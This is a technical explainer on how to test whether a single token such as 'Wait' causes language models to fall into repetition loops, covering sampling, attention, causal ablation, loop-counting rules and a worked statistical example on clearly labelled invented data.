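# Testing whether one input token causes a language model to repeat itself

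## Repetition loops and the tokens blamed for them

A repetition loop is a stretch of a language model's output in which the same sequence of words recurs back to back, often until the software cuts the output off at its length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) prints an example from OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model was given a contest problem that involves pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words, sorting the words alphabetically, and finding the probability that the last one contains G. It counted the pairings correctly, but then kept returning to the fact that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. After a sentence that opens with "Wait, so actually", it produced little except variations on "the word is the same as the pair sorted" for the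 rest of the output.

A reader of that trace might blame "Wait" for the loop, which would mean that the model wouldn't have looped without it. Pipis and colleagues came fairly close to testing this, though for another purpose. They cut the trace right after the "Wait" sentence and had the same model continue from there five times. All five continuations looped. Then they gave the same text to QwQ-32B, the larger "teacher" model whose outputs were used to train OpenThinker-3, and none of its five continuations looped. "Wait" was in the text all ten times, so the word can't be enough to make every model loop. But these reruns don't show whether the small model would have looped without "Wait", because none of them removed it.

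### How a model produces text

Software first splits text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The split depends on spacing, so "Wait" at the start of a line and "Wait" after a space are commonly different tokens. Someone trying to remove every "Wait" could easily miss one of them.

From the tokens so far (the context) the model computes a score for every entry *v* in the vocabulary, its logit *z*(*v*). A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

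*p*(*v*) = exp *z*(*v*) / Σ exp *z*(*w*), with the sum over all entries *w*.

This is the next-token distribution. A separate routine, the sampler, picks one token from it and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model therefore processes its own output as input, just as it does the user's prompt. For example, if the 900th token it generates is "Wait", that "Wait" is an input token at every later step. The repetition loops discussed here could not occur without this feedback.

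Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same context gives the same continuation, barring small numerical differences between runs. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before softmax; values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their total probability to reach a threshold such as 0.9, then draws at random from them.

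Top-p can remove the randomness from sampling, which makes loops harder to escape. If one token has a probability of 0.92 and the threshold is 0.9, the group contains only that token, so the sampler always picks it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. They also show that a low temperature makes locking easier. At temperature 0.7, if the sampler applies temperature first, a raw probability of 0.823 is enough to guarantee that a token is alone in the group. This is consistent with the results of Pipis and colleagues, who found that all the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%, by their rule for counting a loop.

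Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each layer has many of them. At position *t*, a head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector for each position up to and including *t*. Softmax turns the matches into attention weights *a*(*t*, *j*), which add up to 1, and the head's output is an average of value vectors under those weights:

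*o*(*t*) = Σ *a*(*t*, *j*) · *value*(*j*), with the sum over all positions *j* up to *t*.

An attention weight is the share of one head's weighted average that comes from one position. If "Wait" has a weight of 0.4, then 40% of that head's average at that step comes from the position of "Wait".

Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, and the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Blanking the cached entry for "Wait" does not remove any influence it had on the entries for later tokens, because those were computed with "Wait" in the context.

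### Why a loop keeps going

The usual explanation of why models stay in loops comes from measurements on a model with 750 million parameters, which is small by present standards. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". To make many such comparisons, they used teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed text and reading its probabilities without letting it write anything. They fed it a sentence repeated a hundred times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In the first repeat, more than 90% of the tokens already had a higher probability than in the original sentence. With further copies, the probability rose almost without a dip, then levelled off near a ceiling.

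Xu and colleagues named this effect self-reinforcement. The probability rose faster for sentences that the model found likely from the start, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences because it picks the most likely token at each step. The probability also rose for "sentences" of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the effect doesn't require a particular word or a meaningful sentence.

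Chen and Wang repeated the measurement on eleven newer models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 200 copies. They report log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability of the token that continues the loop. The median log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions it was between 6 and 18, depending on the model. At 6, the model has about a 1 in 400 chance of leaving the loop at that token; at 18, the chance is about 1 in 66 million.

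Differences that look tiny on the probability scale matter here because a loop continues only if the model picks the repeating token at every position, so the probabilities multiply. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the chance of twenty more full copies is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If each token has log-odds of 6, the chance is about 61%, and at 18 it is nearly 100%. Loops can also last without locking. Chen and Wang ran Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.6 with every rule that discards unlikely tokens switched off, so that no position could lock. On structured tasks such as tables and lists, 53 of 360 outputs still looped to the length limit, compared with 59 under the developers' recommended settings.

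Inside the loop, then, there is not much of a puzzle. Getting into it is another matter. Pipis and colleagues note that at the beginning of a loop the next-token distribution still looks fairly ordinary, and that the confidence builds up only as the text repeats. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, accordingly treat loop entry (starting to repeat) and loop persistence (continuing once started) as separate risks. For an output that enters a loop once, their reasoning bounds the chance that repetition takes over the text by

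*R* · *ρ*^*ℓ*,

where *R* is the probability of entering a loop at all, *ρ* the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and *ℓ* the number of steps in a row that it takes. Halving *R* halves the bound. Lowering *ρ* from 0.99 to 0.98 with *ℓ* at 100 cuts it by nearly two thirds.

Self-reinforcement explains *ρ* well but *R* poorly. It makes every sentence already in the text somewhat more likely to recur, so it doesn't explain why the loop began where it did. A blamed token is supposed to explain that.

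### Induction heads

Self-reinforcement is probably due in part to induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again, an induction head finds the earlier A and raises the score of B. This is useful because names, formulas and formats recur. In a loop, the head finds the current token in the previous copy and raises the score of the token that followed it, which is the next token of the loop. Each further copy adds another earlier occurrence for the head to find.

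Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how far these heads dominate during repetition. To find them, they built strings of random tokens that contain a pair A B and end in A, so that B is the right continuation. They ran the model on the intact string and on a spoiled one with a random token in place of B. Then they ran the spoiled string again and again, each time pasting in the activity of one head from the intact run, and recorded how much of the lost score for B came back:

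*I* = (patched − spoiled) / (intact − spoiled), where each term is the logit of B in that run.

*I* is near 1 for a head that restores the copying on its own and near 0 for a head that has no part in it. They counted the top 2% of heads as induction heads and tracked, token by token, these heads' share of the total absolute value of *I* over all heads.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that share rose sharply over 512 generated tokens when the task was repetition, and stayed fairly low on two ordinary question sets. Wang and colleagues plot the rise without giving values, but they do give values for entropy, which measures how widely the next-token distribution spreads. Entropy started at similar levels whether the induction heads' share was low (5.2) or high (4.8), but its decay rate was 0.3 when the share was below 0.5 and 1.7 when it was at least 0.65.

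This is decent evidence that copying heads take over during repetition, but weaker evidence about unrequested loops. The prompts told the model to repeat a token a given number of times, up to 512, and the model failed by continuing past that number. Copying heads ought to matter in a task that consists of copying. Wang and colleagues also turned the induction heads down as the output grew longer, and the runaway repetition stopped, which points to a causal role. It is unclear how well the model then kept count, because they write that it followed the requested number accurately up to 512, but their table lists 118.9 for a target of 512.

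An induction head copies whatever text recurs, regardless of which words it contains. If "Wait" is part of the recurring text, the head attends to it along with the other tokens there.

### Observing a token and changing it

The evidence that words like "Wait" cause loops is mostly observational. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compared 50 looping outputs with 50 that did not loop. They listed tokens, such as "But" and "Wait", that often open a sentence and tend to appear where the model's next-token distribution is spread over many candidates. Both the density of these tokens and the share of attention they received peaked in the window just before verbatim repetition began. Duan and colleagues conclude that the attention on these tokens drives the loop. That may be true, but they also found that the reasoning becomes circular for a while before the wording starts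 to repeat. Being stuck on a problem could make a model both write "Wait" more often and end up looping, which would produce the same peak even if the tokens did not cause the loop.

Lee and colleagues instead intervened on 1,000 texts generated with a Llama model. They found the onset of each loop (the position at which the repeated sequence first begins to recur), swapped the first two tokens there for alternatives from the model's own top two candidates, and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the repetition rate, meaning the share of outputs that their rule counts as repetitive, fell from 26.6% to 10.8%, so about three in five loops disappeared after a change of two tokens. Under sampling it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, though some of that drop might have come from the new random draw alone. The greedy result shows that loops can often be disrupted at their onset. It doesn't show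 that any particular word causes them, since the two tokens were whichever ones happened to be there.

To show that a token causes repetition, a researcher has to choose it beforehand and change it while keeping the rest of the context fixed. The chosen token is the target token, and the resulting change in repetition is its causal effect. There are three ways to change it. Ablation removes the target token, either by deleting it from the text or by preventing the model from using it. Replacement puts another token in its place. Amplification increases the token's presence or its weight in the computation, to see whether repetition increases too.

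"The token" can mean a type, such as "Wait" wherever it appears, or an occurrence, such as the "Wait" at one position in one text. In the passage of the OpenThinker trace that ends in the final loop, "Wait" opens three sentences before the loop starts and appears in none of the looping lines that Pipis and colleagues print. Deleting the last of the three leaves the other two in the context, so a loop that survives the deletion would rule out that occurrence as the cause, but not the type. Conversely, "Wait" might raise the repetition rate across thousands of traces and still have had no effect in this one.

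It also matters whether the token came from the prompt or from the model. An experimenter can change a prompt token and rerun the model from the beginning. A generated token is an effect of everything before it, so whatever in the context made "Wait" likely may also have made the loop likely, and it will still be there after "Wait" is removed. Under sampling, a rerun from the start may not produce that "Wait" at all. To test a generated token, the experimenter has to stop the text at that token, change it by hand, and decide what to do with any text after it, since the model generated all of that text with "Wait" in its context.

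## Why strong attention to a token does not show that it causes the repetition

A peak in attention to a token just before repetition starts does not show that the token causes the repetition. Several different causes would produce this peak, and under some of them deleting the token would change nothing. People who blame a token for a loop still often cite its attention weights, which are easy to obtain because the model computes them anyway. Duan and colleagues, for example, found such a peak and used it to argue that words such as "But" and "Wait" cause the repetition.

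### The attention finding

The outputs were responses to LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that Duan and colleagues built to provoke loops, including logic puzzles with many speakers and square roots to hundreds of decimal places. They did much of the analysis on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. At temperature 0.6, it repeated whole sentences in a loop on 37% of the problems. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size without the training in long reasoning, did so on none of them.

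The comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs measured the density of the listed words and the share of attention going to them. Both were highest in the window just before the repetition, compared with a fixed window just after it began, the earlier text, and the outputs that never looped. Another plot shows the attention that went to earlier copies of the same word. It excludes the first tokens of the text and the latest 128, so it doesn't count the "Wait" a sentence or two before the loop, which a reader would be most inclined to blame. None of the plots have printed values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

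The two measurements are also less independent than they look, because the total attention to a group of words rises with the number of words in the group. If 1,000 tokens each receive the same weight, twenty "Wait"s receive 2% of the attention and sixty receive 6%, though the weight on each "Wait" is the same. Attention per occurrence would be better evidence that the model gives these words extra weight.

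Duan and colleagues report no test that removes or replaces the words, in their main text or appendices. Their one intervention adds text. After a sentence had repeated three times, they inserted an instruction similar to "Conclude now and provide the answer." In the 14-billion-parameter model, 68% of the outputs with sentence loops then finished their reasoning within about 4,000 tokens. Every "But" and "Wait" was still in the context, so in those outputs the words weren't enough to keep the model looping after it was told to stop, though they might still have started the loop.

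### Other explanations of the pattern

 

The most likely alternative is that an unsolved problem causes both the loop and words such as "However" and "Wait". Duan and colleagues themselves write that sentence loops begin when a model can neither find a solution nor stop. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out which of twelve people were lying. It found two assignments that seemed to satisfy every statement, but its reasoning assumed there was only one, so it concluded that it had made a mistake and searched for it repeatedly in the same words. The extra answer would explain both the words and the repeated search. If this is the full explanation, deleting the words would not stop the loop.

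The timing is consistent with this. Duan and colleagues built a detector that monitors the model's internal activity for signs of a coming loop. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it caught 76% of sentence loops before they started, on average about 1,900 tokens ahead, but it also gave false alarms on 28% of the outputs that never looped. So the problem often begins well before any sentence repeats. The words may still contribute to it, because they may already be accumulating by then.

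Strong attention to a token can also be a result of repetition. Once a loop is running, attention to the repeated text keeps rising, as expected from induction heads. The window before the loop shouldn't contain verbatim repetition, but by then the model is often repeating the same ideas in slightly different words. A head that attends to earlier copies of "But" will have more of them to attend to in that window.

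In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) gave GPT2-L (762 million parameters) the first five sentences of a story and had it write five more with greedy decoding. About 35% of the consecutive sentences were exact repeats. When the model repeated a sentence, its attention to the prompt changed much less from one sentence to the next than when it wrote something new. This steadier attention might cause the repetition, but it might also be an effect of it, because a model that writes the same sentence twice will probably attend to much the same things both times.

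Dong and colleagues then changed the attention by adding a term to each score before the softmax. The term was larger for sentences that had received little attention so far. Exact repeats fell from 35.43% to 17.49%. This is good evidence that the distribution of attention affects repetition in that model. It doesn't show that any one token causes the repetition, because the change shifted attention between whole sentences.

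A large weight can also have little effect, because a token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. If "Wait" has a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.04. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.1. Although attention weights are never negative, the vector that a head adds can lower the score of the token that would continue the loop, so strong attention to "Wait" could in principle help end the repetition.

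After the first layer, the model computes a token's value vector from information about both the token and the text before it. An attention head that attends to "Wait" may therefore be picking up the fact that the last attempt failed, and the model might have stored that fact at the first word of the sentence even if the word had been different.

### Positions that attract attention

Some positions receive a lot of attention regardless of which token is there. Xiao, Tian and colleagues noticed this while trying to run models on very long texts (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). To save memory, they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. They measured how much this worsened the model's predictions using perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.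 A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, the model had a perplexity of 5,158.07. When they kept the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. The first four tokens of a book can hardly be that informative about a page tens of thousands of tokens later, so Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, which gave a perplexity of 5.60.

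"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" uses the term "attention sinks" for tokens that receive strong attention regardless of their meaning. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when nothing in the context is useful. The first tokens are visible from almost every later position, so models easily learn to put unneeded weight on them. In small models trained from scratch for the paper, a single placeholder token at the start of every text could serve as the sink. One such model had a perplexity of 18.01 with the placeholder in the cache and 1,235 without it.

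Xiao and colleagues also tried a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

*a*(*j*) = exp *s*(*j*) / (1 + Σ exp *s*(*i*)), where *s* is the score before softmax.

This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. If the other scores are low enough, that token receives nearly all the attention weight but contributes nothing to the head's output. It is the extreme case of a token with a large weight and a small value vector.

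Removing a sink still does a lot of damage because its attention weight has to go elsewhere. If a head puts 0.8 on the sink and 0.2 on everything else, removing the sink makes all the other weights five times as large. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks shows that the model depends on having something in those positions, whatever the words are. Someone who only deleted the tokens would wrongly conclude that the model depends heavily on those particular words.

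The attention sinks at the start of the text can't explain Duan and colleagues' plot that excludes those tokens. But the words on their list typically open sentences, and a head that attends to sentence openings would attend to "Wait" just as it would to "The" or "So". Comparing "Wait" with ordinary words in the same position would help to show whether the head attends to the word itself or to its position.

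### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before reasoning models existed, researchers argued about whether attention shows which words cause a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and here used one attention layer to combine the results into an answer. They deleted each word in turn, measured how much the output changed, and compared the ranking of words by this change with their ranking by attention weight. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the data set and the class.

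Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. They found a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", that also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random moved the score by a median of only 0.006. But changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are almost enough to make the diagnosis.

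Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so substituting other weights for one text at a time breaks the link that made them meaningful. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of an output without being the only one. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. When they made all the weights equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on a set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, which helps explain why shuffling the weights did little harm there.

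They also found evidence that the recurrent network's attention weights carried some information about which words matter. They trained a simpler network, which processes each word in isolation, to recognise diabetes from the hospital records. It scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent network's attention weights.

But Wiegreffe and Pinter called the comparison between attention weights and the effects of deleting words convincing, and did not dispute it. That comparison matters most for finding what causes a loop, because deleting a word and recording the change is an ablation. Their defence of attention could be right even if attention is a poor guide to what an ablation would do.

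Serrano and Smith got a more mixed result in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the network's decision flipped. Then they did the same with another weight chosen at random. They describe the results for single weights as tentatively favourable to attention, but in many cases neither change flipped the decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends using input saliency methods to rank input tokens by importance, since they exist for that purpose.

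Jain and Wallace tested mostly small classifiers, and they note that they did not test text generation. They suspected that attention disagreed with the other measures because recurrent networks mix information between positions before applying attention, so a weight on one position isn't really a weight on one word. Attention agreed much better with the other measures in networks that did no such mixing. Their guess also applies to today's language models, which mix information between positions in every layer.

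### Using attention to choose candidates

More recently, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used data to learn how attention relates to ablation. They started from the observation that attention heads differ. When they asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report, it listed the distances of his three field goals. One head attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging attention over all the heads gave the highest score to what looks like an arbitrary token.

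Their method gives each head *h* a coefficient *θ*(*h*) and scores a token *s* by

score(*s*) = Σ *θ*(*h*) · *A*(*h*, *s*), with the sum over all heads,

where *A*(*h*, *s*) is the attention from head *h* to *s*, averaged over the output of interest. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ablated a random half or so of the tokens in each, 32 times over, by blocking attention to them. They recorded how probable the original output remained and fitted the coefficients to predict this.

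On new texts, the learned scores predicted the effects of ablation about as well as methods that run dozens of ablations for every text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging predicted them poorly. They also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, for tracing its final answer back to its earlier reasoning. So attention contains a good deal of information about causal influence, but finding out which heads provide it took 64,000 ablations.

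Such a score does not measure what causes a loop. It predicts the probability of one fixed output, whereas a claim about repetition concerns what the model writes when it is free to continue differently. It also adds up the tokens' separate contributions. If any one of three "Wait"s is enough to start the loop, removing one has no effect and removing all three has a large effect, which a sum of separate scores cannot represent. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images, and uses only samples in which the model reached the correct answer. A predictor trained only on such samples might not work on outputs that are going wrong.

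Attention is still useful for deciding what to test. Testing every token in a 5,000-token trace would require 5,000 edited versions of the trace and, under sampling, several continuations of each. Attention scores can cut the list to a few dozen tokens in less time than one ordinary run of the model over the text. It makes sense to compute them for the first repeated passage, because in later copies the heads will mostly attend to the previous copy.

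The list should also include some tokens with low scores. An early "Wait" can lead the model into a line of reasoning that later turns into a loop. By then, the heads may attend to that reasoning and hardly at all to the "Wait".

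## Stating the claim and measuring repetition

The claim "This 'Wait' drives the loop" can be about one occurrence of "Wait" or every occurrence, and about why the model starts looping or why it keeps looping. Each version needs a different experiment, so the experimenter has to pick a version first.

### Turning a suspicion into a claim

A testable version might read: "On contest mathematics problems, under greedy decoding, replacing the last 'Wait' before the onset with 'So' lowers the share of this model's outputs that loop." This fixes the occurrence, the prompts, the decoding rule, the change and the outcome. The effect is then

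effect = (repetition rate with the target token) − (repetition rate with the token changed).

Both rates must use the same contexts, the same rule for counting loops and the same length limit. An effect of 0.25 means that the token adds 25 loops per hundred outputs compared with its replacement, so a different replacement could give a different effect.

The choice of prompts limits how large the effect can be. Pipis and colleagues took the 20 hardest and 20 easiest problems from four contest papers and found that OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped on 51% of the hard ones and 13% of the easy ones under greedy decoding. On the easy problems, no token could account for more than 13 percentage points of looping. The choice of prompts can also change the kind of loop. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems, often because it found the answer and then kept announcing that it would present it. A token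 that starts those loops may have nothing to do with the loops that occur when the model is stuck on a problem.

To test whether a token causes the model to enter a loop, the experimenter cuts the text off before the repetition starts, changes the token and lets the model continue. Testing whether the token keeps a loop going requires a text that already contains several copies of the loop. The experimenter then changes the token and measures how long the model keeps repeating.

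A token can be necessary for a loop, sufficient for one, or both. It is necessary if the loop would not have happened with the token changed. It is sufficient in a given context if the model loops with the token there and would not have looped otherwise. Across many contexts, necessity is the share of loops that stop when the token is changed, and sufficiency is the share of non-looping contexts that start to loop when the token is inserted. Someone who collects and edits only looping outputs can measure necessity but not sufficiency.

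### Counting loops

There is no standard rule for deciding whether an output loops. Lee and colleagues use coverage, the fraction of the output that one short sequence accounts for. For a sequence *r* of *N* tokens (an *n*-gram) in an output of *T* tokens,

coverage(*r*) = *N* × (number of places where *r* occurs) / *T*.

They take the *n*-gram with the highest coverage and count the output as repetitive if that coverage reaches a threshold. In their experiments, *N* runs from 4 to 16 and the threshold is 30%. The algorithm in their appendix differs slightly from the formula. It uses the most frequent *n*-gram only to find the distance between copies, then reconstructs the whole repeated segment and measures that segment's coverage.

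Pipis and colleagues count an output as looping if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times anywhere in the text. They had also tried looser settings. Requiring only that a 10-gram appear at least 10 times raised the measured looping rate of OpenThinker-3 1.5B from 30% to 84%, but they read the additional outputs and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a derivation that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

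Chen and Wang require strict periodicity, meaning that the copies follow each other with nothing in between. A span of at least 4 tokens must occur at least 5 times in a row, and the copies together must cover at least 60 tokens.

These rules can disagree about an obvious loop. Suppose a 1,000-token output ends with a 40-token sentence repeated 12 times in a row.

- Chen and Wang's rule counts it, since 12 copies cover 480 tokens.
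- Pipis and colleagues' rule does not, because no 30-gram appears 20 times.
- Lee and colleagues' formula gives at most 16 × 12 / 1,000, or 19%, which is below the threshold. Their appendix algorithm does count it, because the full sentence covers 48% of the output.

Suppose the sentence has a number near its start that goes up by one in each copy ("Attempt 7", "Attempt 8"), and 25 copies fill the whole output. The output fails the strict periodicity rule because no two copies are identical. But the rest of the sentence contains a 30-gram that appears 25 times and a 16-gram with 40% coverage, so the output meets the other two rules.

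Coverage also depends heavily on output length. Lee and colleagues generated texts of 100 or 200 tokens, where 30% is a few sentences. In a 30,000-token reasoning trace, a loop would have to fill about 9,000 tokens to reach 30%.

The rule for counting loops changes the size of the measured effect, even when both rates use the same rule. Chen and Wang counted loops in 1,780 outputs with and without DRY, a sampler setting that penalises tokens for extending a verbatim match with earlier text. When they required only 3 copies and 30 tokens, DRY reduced the number of loops from 309 to 129, a drop of 10 percentage points in the loop rate. When they required 10 copies and 150 tokens, the number fell from 169 to 90, a drop of 4 points. DRY helped under both rules, and before believing a result about "Wait", it is worth checking that the effect also has the same direction under a loose and a strict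 rule.

Strict periodicity is a sensible default because it is closest to the meaning of "repetition loop" used here. The experimenter should set the numerical criteria in advance, then repeat the count with looser and stricter ones. The count should include only text written after the edit, because the original and edited texts are identical before it.

### The chance that a loop continues

A count of loops treats an output that barely escaped the same as one that was never close to looping. For persistence, teacher forcing on the written-out loop gives a finer measure. If *k* copies are already in the context, Chen and Wang show that

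P(at least *m* more copies) = *Q*(*k*) × *Q*(*k* + 1) × … × *Q*(*k* + *m* − 1),

where *Q*(*j*) is the probability of completing one more copy after *j* copies. It is itself the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that copy, after the sampler has made its adjustments. The formula is exact, because as long as the loop continues, the context at every step is known in advance. In a check with real sampling, the loop survived in 78.9% of runs, and the formula gave 78.6%.

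A three-token loop must continue for 30 tokens to produce ten more copies. If each of those tokens has a probability of 0.95, the chance of this is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 0.21. At 0.80 per token, it is about 0.001. (Real probabilities tend to rise from copy to copy, but constant ones are easier to follow.) If the probability per token is 0.95 with "Wait" in the context and 0.80 with "So" in its place, then "Wait" raises the chance of ten more copies by about 0.21 when the sampler draws from the full distribution.

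Top-p sampling changes this a great deal. With a threshold of 0.9, a probability of 0.95 locks every position, so the loop survives with certainty. At 0.80 the sampler needs a second token. If the strongest rival has a probability of 0.10, the two together just reach 0.9, and everything else drops out. Lee and colleagues write the probability of staying in the loop for one more step as

*ρ* = *a* / (*a* + *e*),

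where *a* is the total probability of the kept tokens that continue the loop and *e* that of the kept tokens that leave it. Here *ρ* is 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, and its 30th power is about 0.03.

Greedy decoding locks a position whenever the loop's token is the most probable one, which is true in both cases.

| Decoding rule | Survival at 0.95 per token | Survival at 0.80 per token | Difference |
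|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same change in the model's probabilities can have a moderate effect, an enormous one or none, depending on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small change. If the loop's token falls from 0.45 to 0.40 at one position while a rival rises from 0.40 to 0.45, survival drops from 1 to 0. A result obtained under greedy decoding may not hold for users who run the model at temperature 0.6, so any statement of the effect should name the decoding rule.

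The chance of leaving a loop also varies between models. After 200 copies, with sampling from the full distribution, Chen and Wang found a median chance of leaving of about 10% per copy in Llama-3.2-3B and about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. At those rates, the probability of ten more copies would be roughly 35% in Llama and 99.8% in Qwen. A token could therefore visibly affect how long Llama keeps repeating at that stage, but it would need to cause a very large change in the probabilities to have a visible effect in Qwen.

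The survival product follows only one loop text, which is a serious limitation. With "So" in place of "Wait", the model might abandon that sentence and loop on another, and the measure would still count this as a success. The survival product also doesn't give *R*, the probability of entering any loop. There are far too many possible loops to write out, so estimating *R* requires generating text with the model and counting how often it loops.

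### Two hundred invented traces

This example uses invented data to show the arithmetic. A reasoning model solves 200 different problems under greedy decoding, and 80 of the traces loop. In each looping trace, the target token is the last "Wait" before the loop's onset. The other 120 traces have no onset, so the experimenter assigns each the onset position of a looping trace of similar length and targets the last "Wait" before that position. The experimenter cuts every trace right after its target token, replaces "Wait" with "So", and lets the model continue.

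After the replacement, 56 of the 80 loops stop, and 6 of the other 120 traces start to loop. That leaves 30 loops.

| | Loops with "So" | Does not loop with "So" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops with "Wait" | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Does not loop with "Wait" | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The repetition rate is 40% with "Wait" and 15% with "So", an effect of 25 percentage points. "Wait" was necessary for 56 of the 80 loops that occur with it (70%), meaning that those contexts don't loop with "So". It was sufficient in 56 of the 170 contexts that don't loop with "So" (33%). In the other 114, putting "Wait" back doesn't cause a loop, so "Wait" explains the loops that did occur better than it predicts new ones.

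Could the difference be chance? An ordinary test for comparing two percentages would treat the 80 and the 30 as if they came from unrelated sets of problems, but each problem appears in both. McNemar's test uses the pairs. It ignores the 138 traces that came out the same way both times, since they carry no information about the direction of the effect, and looks at the 62 that switched. If the replacement had no systematic effect, a switch would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The usual statistic is

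*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (56 − 6)² / 62 ≈ 40.3,

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of switches in each direction. Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance. The exact calculation, the probability that 62 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 56 to 6, gives about 3 in 100 billion.

The test says nothing about how large the effect is, so it should come with an interval. The standard error of the paired difference is

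√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(62 − 12.5) / 200 ≈ 0.035,

which puts the effect between about 18 and 32 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the experimenter had used separate problems for "Wait" and "So", the interval would have run from about 17 to 33, and matching the precision of the paired design would have taken about half as many problems again in each group.

All of this assumes the traces are independent. Editing five "Wait"s in each of 40 traces would also produce 200 pairs, but a problem the model can't solve would probably be counted five times. A tiny *p*-value only shows that this replacement changes the outcome. Replacing some other word might have stopped loops too, so the experiment also needs placebo edits.

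### Greedy runs that differ

In the invented data, every switch counts as an effect of the replacement, because greedy decoding involves no random draw. But real greedy runs can differ when repeated. Pipis and colleagues obtained five greedy continuations from QwQ-32B and got two versions, one that reached the right answer and one that missed a case.

This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. That order depends partly on how many requests the software processes at once. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one fixed prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The output from a batch of eight identical prompts diverged from the solo run at token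 58, while the outputs from the other three kinds matched the solo run. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it shows that such divergence happens but not how often.

Reasoning models seem especially prone to numerical nondeterminism. Their top two candidates for the next token are often almost tied, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% across hardware and batch settings. In a 32-bit format, it hardly varied.

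An experimenter can deal with this by running the unedited texts twice. If some texts loop in only one of the two identical runs, the number that do shows how much of the 56 and the 6 might be noise. Using 32-bit numbers and processing the original and edited texts in batches of the same size also help.

### Repeated sampling and shared random numbers

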